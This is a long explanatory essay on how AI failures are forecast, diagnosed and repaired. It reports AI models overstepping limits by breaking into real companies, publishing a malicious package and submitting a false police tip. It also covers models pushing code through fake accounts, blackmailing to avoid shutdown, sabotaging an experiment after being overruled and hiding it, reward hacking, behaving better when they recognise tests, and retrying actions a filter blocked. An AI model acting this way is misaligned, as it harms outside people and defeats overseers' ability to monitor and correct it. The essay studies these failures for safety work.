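A company that tests a model on 1,000 prompts without a failure can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, by the rule of three. If the model answers a billion prompts a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean three million failures daily. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to get more information from the same prompts.

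A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that looks safe may still produce a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. The method measures this chance, called the prompt's elicitation probability. Researchers can estimate it by running the same prompt many times, or by calculating directly how likely the model is to produce a particular answer. Each prompt then gets a probability instead of a pass or fail, and the highest probabilities show how close the model is to failing.

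Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−c),

where C and c are constants. There is some theoretical reason to expect this, from the mathematics of the largest values in big samples. The researchers take the ten highest probabilities in a test, fit C and c to them, and calculate Q(n) for a much larger n.

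In an invented example, one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4. Under the formula, it shrinks by the same factor, two-thirds, with every further tenfold increase in prompts:

| One prompt in | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2% |
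| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7% |

A company that tested 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see no failures. According to the forecast, the worst of 100,000 prompts will probably fail about once in 60 tries.

Many small risks can also add up. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%.

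Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000.

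Those results are useful, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make an AI model look safe to release.

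The researchers also gave a model different roles in multiple-choice questions and tested whether it would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no role in the test had yet made the model prefer the bad choice, which is when a company most needs a forecast.

The method relies on later prompts resembling the test prompts. Ordinary users' prompts may stay similar for a while, but attackers change theirs when the first ones fail. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in prompts, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue that far but did not test it.

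Researchers also have to decide in advance which behaviour to look for. OpenAI could have used such a forecast in April 2025 only if it had already written a test for sycophancy. The method would not have predicted Anthropic's misrouted requests, because the fault was in the servers and they increased when the traffic changed.

Companies can make test prompts more realistic by using records of real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour, made by simulating the model's use on internal traffic from Codex, the company's programming tool. Employees' requests are probably a better guide to other programmers' requests than to the general public's.

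### When agents work in teams

A model that behaves well alone may behave worse in a group of copies of itself. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All nine used the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between them.

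Teams of agents generally gave less weight to safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company could not have predicted either result by testing the model alone, or even by testing a team on the other task.

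Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents assigned one part of the job often never tested the whole program, and those that noticed patients at risk were more likely to treat the risk as someone else's responsibility. On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

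The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is open to bias because the Claude model that judged the agents' behaviour from the transcripts was given each run's final result beforehand. It had to support its judgements with quotations, which should reduce the bias but not remove it. On the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

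Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager first write a shared safety specification, and to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any part of it. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents, but the recovery was less complete on the news task with Opus 4.6.

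The study, which an Anthropic programme supported, covered only Claude models, and its tasks forced a conflict between safety and cost that many real jobs don't have. Still, customers can build teams that the model's maker has never tried. A company could test some common arrangements before release, but there are too many to test them all, so it would also need to monitor how teams behave once customers use them.

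## Can a failing AI model be diagnosed and repaired like a program?

When an AI model misbehaves, its maker can often return to the previous version, as OpenAI did after GPT-4o began flattering its users. But a lasting repair requires a diagnosis, and these are the two steps of the feedback loop where models differ most from ordinary programs. The gym firm's programmer traced the renewal failure to one line, changed it and checked the result. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and engineers can rarely identify which ones make it ignore an instruction.

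Suppose the gym firm adds an AI assistant that sometimes promises refunds the gyms don't offer. The firm could add an instruction not to promise refunds, but the assistant may stop following it in a long conversation. A filter may also block correct answers about refunds members are owed. Further training on examples of good answers might make the assistant more likely to avoid any discussion of payments. Testing it only with questions about refunds would not reveal that side effect.

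Some failures of AI products have ordinary causes, such as the misrouted requests that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. Failures are harder to diagnose and repair when the software works but the model does something it shouldn't. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of one group of such incidents.

### How Claude models entered real systems

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can attack computers. In a capture-the-flag test, the model has to break into a machine on a closed network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access. But in some tests built by Irregular, an outside company, a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, and neither company noticed.

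On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found in 141,006 test runs:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs and reached a database of customer records.
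- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python language. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published its report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Such problems are usually detected when someone affected complains, but no complaint had come for up to three months.

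### The search that missed a case

Anthropic's first search, which relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in the testing software prevented it from doing so. The model tried to end the task seven more times. It also found a way onto the internet, where it broke into another organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

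Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A program first searched them for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

That is reassuring, but finding four known cases says little about how many unknown ones the scan would miss. If it catches each incident with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of catching all four is q⁴. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

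q = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47.

At 95% confidence, the result therefore shows only that the scan catches at least about half of such incidents. Even that estimate may be too high, because the scan's designers already knew about these four incidents.

### The October disclosures

Anthropic then looked for less serious cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes models that ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, got around fees or access controls, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier four, with minimal effects outside the company.

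One incident shows how slow detection can be even when the action is public. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police learned of it from Anthropic 81 days later, on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

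Another case became clearer only after journalists asked about it. In late October, Anthropic confirmed that Claude had obtained vote counts from a Georgia state website without paying the usual fee (Bot Mutiny, *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms*, 2026). Claude was working on an internal statistics project, and nobody had asked it to get around the fee. It did not access individual voters' records. The website probably belonged to the state agency that Anthropic had mentioned without naming two weeks earlier.

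Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the October report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate or tell later whether it has fallen. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring was reliable. The new tools blocked every case in the report, but the company already knew about those failures.

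### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic said the first three incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Its main evidence was the models' chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a task. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet it could see was a simulation. If it really treated the targets as simulated, the obvious repair was to disconnect the tests from the internet.

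By September Anthropic had decided that it had relied too heavily on the models' own explanations. Its researchers had gone back to chosen points in the transcripts, changed one thing and run the model again many times. This is the nearest equivalent to setting a test computer's clock to 29 February, except that the model does not do the same thing each time, so the result is how often a behaviour occurs.

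The researchers first showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the model had clearly said so in only about 1% of its actions during the incident. The researchers then replayed the moment when the model committed to publishing the package. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model went on acting outside the test network in about 45% of runs with or without the added evidence. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the machine was on the public internet, and even then, in 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

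Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It recognized the company as real but treated the attack as permitted. In replays, it acted against the company 69% of the time, and a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and an instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Two models that had acted similarly therefore needed different repairs, which their actions alone would not have revealed.

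Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models as well as to the open connection. It calls the faults recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The replays make this diagnosis more convincing than the July one. They are still less exact than a programmer's test, because they began partway through a transcript and other AI models judged many of the results.

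### Looking for the cause in training

A programmer who finds a faulty line can usually look up who added it and why. Anthropic searched for an equivalent in Mythos 5's training and did not find a single root cause.

The search focused on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If a task has a loophole, training can reward cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training attempts, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that its surroundings were simulated. It was right about the simulation, because the websites in those tasks were imitations. These excuses became rarer as training went on, so it is unclear whether training taught the model to make them.

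Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 probably did contribute. The first version was trained partly on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where the model earned a reward only by stopping. Anthropic suspected that these tasks made the model lazy and left them out of the second version. The second version did slightly worse on tests of its behaviour, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it, which the company now considers a mistake.

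A later experiment supports that view. Researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, while the version that Anthropic had chosen scored 4.1. The missing tasks explain part of the problem, but not why Mythos 5 did so much worse than other models. Engineers writing postmortems of ordinary software often find several causes too, but they can usually inspect each one in the code or procedures.

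### Can retraining remove the fault?

The closest thing to a software repair is to return to a saved copy of the model and resume training from there. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding excessive caveats to its answers to exploit a reward for honesty. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks that had taught these habits and resumed. It lost so little training because it caught the habits early. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had not detected similar habits until late in that model's training.

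By spring Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month, as a software team stops releases after using up its error budget. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments (the simulated settings where the model practises) for problems such as loopholes and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. The checks were imperfect because human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

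To see whether such flaws matter, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. It then tested the model in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The model attacked in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's production models never did. Before this training, the same model had not misbehaved to the same degree in similar simulations. The experiment is good evidence that flawed training can cause this kind of behaviour, but it does not show how much the smaller number of flaws in ordinary training contributed to the real incidents.

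Anthropic also tested newer models in simulations that recreated the conditions of the incidents. The table gives the share of runs in which each model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, and the share of runs on other coding tasks in which it tried to break out of its test environment.

| Model | Severely harmful action in capture-the-flag test | Attempt to leave the test environment |
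|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

If Anthropic ran the capture-the-flag test 150 times with each model, as its report suggests, each rate has a standard error of three or four percentage points. The gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be chance. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 recovered from an unusually bad result, but they did no better on that test than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Results on the second test improved more steadily.

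The absolute rates mean less, because an AI auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and the capture-the-flag task had no permitted solution.

### When a model can recognise the test

The gym program handles 29 February the same way on a test computer as in a gym, but an AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. This makes a repair to the model harder to verify.

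The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July, after deliberately giving the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Someone had apparently pressured the maintainer of XZ in the same way. The institute reports that the model's actions caused no real-world harm.

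In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model has written that its surroundings are simulated.

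The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they noticed the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the models behaved well because they noticed, the simulations exaggerate the improvement. But in Anthropic's replications, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they had said that the environment was fake, so a more convincing simulation might have produced lower rates of severe harm. Ruling out either possibility would require better tests.

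### Which training carries over to new situations?

A useful repair has to work in situations its makers did not test. In 2025, models from Anthropic and other developers blackmailed a fictional employee in some simulations to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic described attempts to correct this in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026).

The company's ordinary safety training, which used conversations, had little effect on models using tools to carry out tasks. In an experiment with a smaller model, adding more of this training reduced the misbehaviour only slightly and soon stopped helping, according to part of the report reprinted by MarketNews. Training directly on scenarios like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. This is similar to fixing a leap-year bug by making the program return the right answer only for 29 February 2024.

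Less direct training worked better. When researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. The Jerusalem Post reports that explaining the principles and showing good behaviour worked better than examples alone, and that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have scored perfectly on the tests that included blackmail.

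Perfect scores on an old test do not rule out new failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other scenarios that would make models misbehave. In one, a model at a fictional AI company had objected to an experiment, but its managers had decided to go ahead. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported success. Claude Opus 4.8 interfered in five of 20 runs but told the team each time.

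These rates are not a fair ranking, because the researchers developed the scenario by testing it on certain models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They show that after one kind of misbehaviour is removed, others remain to be found.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov's results are compatible with this, as they show that some methods generalize better than others in particular tests. But a developer can't assume that a model will apply a lesson in new situations just because its training included the reasons for it.

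### Instructions and filters as quick patches

A new instruction takes minutes to write and needs no training. In the Mythos 5 replays, reminding the model to touch only the systems named in its task made it stop 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time after it had taken three more turns. An instruction is therefore a weak repair for an agent that works for hours, unless software keeps repeating it.

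A filter, or classifier, is a separate program that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it. Companies update their misuse filters much as they patch software. When someone finds a wording that gets past a filter, the company collects examples, retrains the filter and installs the new version on its own servers. Every customer gets the update at once, which avoids the long delays before owners installed the patches against Code Red and WannaCry.

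However, a filter leaves the model's abilities in place. The Heartbleed patch rejected every message with a false length, whereas a filter recognises patterns and may miss a reworded request. A stricter filter also blocks more legitimate work. Because malicious requests are rare, even a filter with a low rate of false alarms can block far more harmless requests than malicious ones.

Anthropic's filters against cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents the company first reported, but they were off because they would also have blocked the tests. Another filter, which checks an agent's actions in Claude Code, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. When this filter blocked Mythos 5 in a replay, the model often tried a slightly different version of the same action.

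A repair can cause a failure elsewhere. One monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. If they had hidden the reasoning permanently, the monitor would have missed the internal research model, which it caught only because that model's reasoning described the harm it was doing. Anthropic added a second monitor for its internal use of the models.

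### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from everyone. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to shut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds. iAfrica reports that the order was nominally about foreign nationals, but that Anthropic had to disable both models for all users worldwide. The dispute seems to have concerned software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 could find if someone got around its safeguards. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic said that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. The recall worked, and by late August Anthropic was again describing Fable 5 as a model that customers used.

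When a model's weights are open, anyone may download and run them. As with GPT-2, the maker can publish a better version but cannot take back existing copies. An old copy is like the offline gym computer that never received the renewal-date patch, except that the copy's owner may want to keep the defect. The owner can also run the model without the maker's filters or retrain it to remove its refusals.

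Open weights let outside researchers examine a model directly, repeat experiments on a version that never changes, and share their own corrections. Users can also refuse a bad update. These benefits are greatest for failures that users want to fix, such as wrong answers. If the problem is deliberate misuse, the people misusing the model have no reason to install a repair, so the maker has to find the danger before publishing the weights.

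### Who investigates, and who has to report?

Anthropic made the models and was also the first to investigate the incidents. It did not blame its partner, and treated the repairs as if they were its own responsibility. Its later correction makes its account more credible, but outsiders still depend on Anthropic for most of the evidence.

METR's inquiry is meant to provide an independent check. Under an agreement announced in September, METR could examine transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended. Anthropic found the fourth incident before the inquiry began, while preparing records for METR.

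Both companies have since made outside access more regular. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements are voluntary, and the companies set their terms.

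Some reporting is required by law. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine these companies a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for an initial report, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, generally allows 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

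These laws would probably have added little in the Claude cases. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents six days after finding them. California's law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in to a company's database or a false tip to the police would probably not qualify. Its deadline also starts at discovery, so even a much stricter version would not have shortened the seven months in which nobody noticed the January incident.

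## Does learning from failure still work if a failure is hidden or cannot be undone?

When Anthropic learned in August 2026 that one of its models had broken into another organisation's machine in January, it could still investigate the failure and train later models differently. Learning from failure can still work when detection is late, as long as somebody eventually notices the failure and can still make a repair. Some researchers argue that a capable enough AI system could prevent both by hiding its faults until people could no longer correct it.

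### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of MIRI, a research institute he co-founded. It concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky wrote that developers must solve alignment on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if it had the wrong goals. They can learn from the mistakes of weaker systems, but a failure on that try would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He thought that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

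Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made the same case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, describes a hypothetical test of whether a colleague called Bob would make a safe dictator, in which he first plays dictator of a town. Bob would know that the townspeople could still throw him out, so his good behaviour would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Jia Tan's two years of useful work on XZ Utils were weak evidence of good intentions for much the same reason.

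The argument rests on three premises:

1. Above some level of capability, an AI system could stop people from correcting it.
2. Lessons from weaker systems do not carry over reliably enough to a system above that level.
3. A system may behave well in a test because it recognises the test, or because the test gives it no real chance to take control.

It also assumes that a system with the wrong goals would use its chance. Yudkowsky expects this because resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal.

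Engineers have dealt with irreversible failures on a smaller scale. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky describes the loss of Viking 1, an American lander that had worked on Mars for six years. In November 1982, engineers sent it a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the program that pointed the lander's antenna, so the lander lost contact with Earth and could not receive a correction. CrowdStrike's 2024 update also left many computers unable to download the fix, but their owners could repair them by hand.

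### Is there a point of no return?

Nobody has seen an AI system cross such a threshold, so the evidence for it is indirect. In 2026 people could still correct the most capable models. Anthropic switched off two of them worldwide when the US government ordered it to, and no published incident involved a model that its maker could not stop.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings, criticized *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) but accepted that the threshold probably exists. He thought powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from people, perhaps in something like an abrupt coup. He disagreed about how suddenly such systems would appear, because he expected AI to improve research gradually. By the time one system could easily overpower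 people, he expected others to have already transformed science or done serious harm in more ordinary ways.

Gradual progress does not remove the threshold. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* pointed out that people would still have to apply what they learned while failures were observable to a time when failure "kills the observer". Gradual progress should make that easier, because the last system below the threshold would be more like the first one above it. But developers may not know which system is the last one below the threshold.

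Some people hope to avoid the problem by having several very capable AI systems police one another. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this arrangement would also have to work the first time.

### How much carries over from weaker systems?

Yudkowsky gives a rough argument for expecting many problems to appear late. One of these problems is that a system may deceive its makers by deliberately looking better behaved than it is, which only a fairly capable system can do. If that problem appears at about the average time, around half of the others will first appear after it.

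Christiano answered that researchers can study deception in weaker systems before it becomes dangerous. He argued that solving it would let them go on to study the later problems, which hardly matter if deception remains unsolved. He also expected developers to keep training their systems as capability rose, which would avoid one large leap from safe to dangerous conditions. He accepted the idea of a critical try but complained that Yudkowsky often confused it with the claim that people can learn nothing beforehand.

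In 2026 Yudkowsky denied making that claim. His example is Mars Observer, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1993, three days before it was due to orbit Mars. NASA had experience from earlier probes, understood the physics very well and could test equipment in vacuum chambers. The likely cause was a valve that leaked fuel vapour during eleven months of weightless flight, conditions that no test on Earth had reproduced. Earlier lessons helped the spacecraft get almost to Mars but did not prevent its loss.

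The dispute is therefore mostly about how much learning carries over. One reader made this point in the comments on *Irretrievability* and added that the essay's historical examples cannot settle how much carries over in the case of AI.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the amount matters. Suppose that ten separate problems could each make a system above the threshold fail disastrously, and that developers have a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one beforehand. The chance that they fix all ten is

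0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

If developers have a 99% chance of fixing each of ten problems, they have about a 90% chance of fixing all ten. In ordinary software, developers who fix nine defects out of ten have done well, because the tenth leads to an incident and a patch. The calculation overstates the risk if some of the missed problems would do limited harm, and understates it if there are more than ten problems.

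In Anthropic's experiments with Claude, some kinds of training carried over to new situations better than others. But people could supervise all of the tasks, so the results are little evidence of whether training would carry over to a system that could overpower its supervisors.

There is better evidence that deception appears early enough to study. In a lecture, Christiano used the case of the Claude agent that created fake accounts during the UK AI Security Institute's test. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he described the agent lying to the maintainer and hiding what it had done. The case fits his 2022 reply, because researchers could examine the model and its maker could train a better one. However, this deception was clumsy, and catching it does not show that anyone would catch a more skilful attempt.

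### Can models recognise tests?

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Models were given 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 collections and asked how likely each one was to come from a test. Given one test and one real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher probability 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people. Models did better when the transcript showed an agent carrying out a task.

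A model's ability to recognise a test matters most if it changes what the model does. Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence that it does in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Their training cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and it broke fewer rules when it thought so. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. Anthropic reported the same year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test in about 13% of the company's automated audits.

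*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Christiano was telling audiences that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants. In incidents that year, Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. What a model writes about being in a test is therefore an unreliable guide to both its surroundings and what it will do.

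Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share p of real opportunities, and that it recognises a share r of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will then see it misbehave in only p(1 − r) of their tests. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, they need about

3/(p(1 − r))

tests. If p is 1%, that means 300 tests for a model that never recognises them, 3,000 for one that recognises 90%, and 30,000 for one that recognises 99%. No number is enough if the model recognises them all.

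Real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it shows only how a model behaves in the situations that arise. If a model could not have taken control in any of a million conversations, those conversations test its ordinary behaviour but not what it would do if it could take control. With zero trials of that situation, the rule of three gives no upper limit on the failure rate.

Hubinger and colleagues also found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that hidden behaviour in a model can survive the usual safety training.

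Besides making tests more realistic, developers can study a model's internal workings for signs of a plan it has not mentioned. One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay hoped that catching a critical failure in time this way could turn it into an ordinary one. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that either approach would be enough. They argue that a model fooled by a fake weapon is less capable than one that can build a real weapon, and that the internal signs researchers learn to read in the weaker model may not mean the same thing in the stronger one. That is a good reason not to rely on these methods alone, but they could still catch problems in many systems well below the threshold.

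### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) proposes releasing AI systems gradually, starting with less powerful ones, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. The company learns from each release how people use and misuse a model, and governments and the public have time to respond before the next one.

OpenAI's later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), says the company once expected human-level AI to arrive at a single moment, and so treated early systems such as GPT-2 with more caution than their abilities seemed to require. The company now sees that moment as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and on this view the best way to prepare for the next system is to gain experience with the current one.

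The record supports part of this case. OpenAI did not have a test for sycophancy until millions of people had used a sycophantic model, and no laboratory would have thought of everything those users tried. But iterative deployment teaches a company most about failures that its customers notice and dislike. Christiano pointed out in 2022 that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so they will not have to solve it until it is too late. Customers who would leave a web service that loses their data will keep using a model that does excellent work while hiding its goals.

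The case also depends on each release being a small step from the last. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that the balance of benefits and risks could shift, and said it would then change its plans for continuous deployment.

### Does slow adoption give society time?

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects spread only as fast as people adopt it. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, organisations adopt new methods decades after researchers invent them. One reason is that nobody can anticipate every condition in which a complex model will have to work.

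Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis. It appeared accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One cause was that its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is often a sign that the doctor suspects sepsis. They conclude that a system would have to perform well in less important work before anyone trusted it with serious decisions. They treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

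The sepsis tool also shows the limits of this reply. Researchers could compare its predictions with what happened to the patients, and the tool was not trying to mislead them. Like Bob, a deceptive system might pass every early trial to reach the later ones. A system can also do harm without being adopted by hospitals or governments. The models in the 2026 incidents reached outside organisations through an internet connection during tests.

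*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 rejoinder, says some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. If so, they underestimated how fast capabilities would grow, but their argument about institutions could still be right, since a capable model does not by itself change a hospital's procedures.

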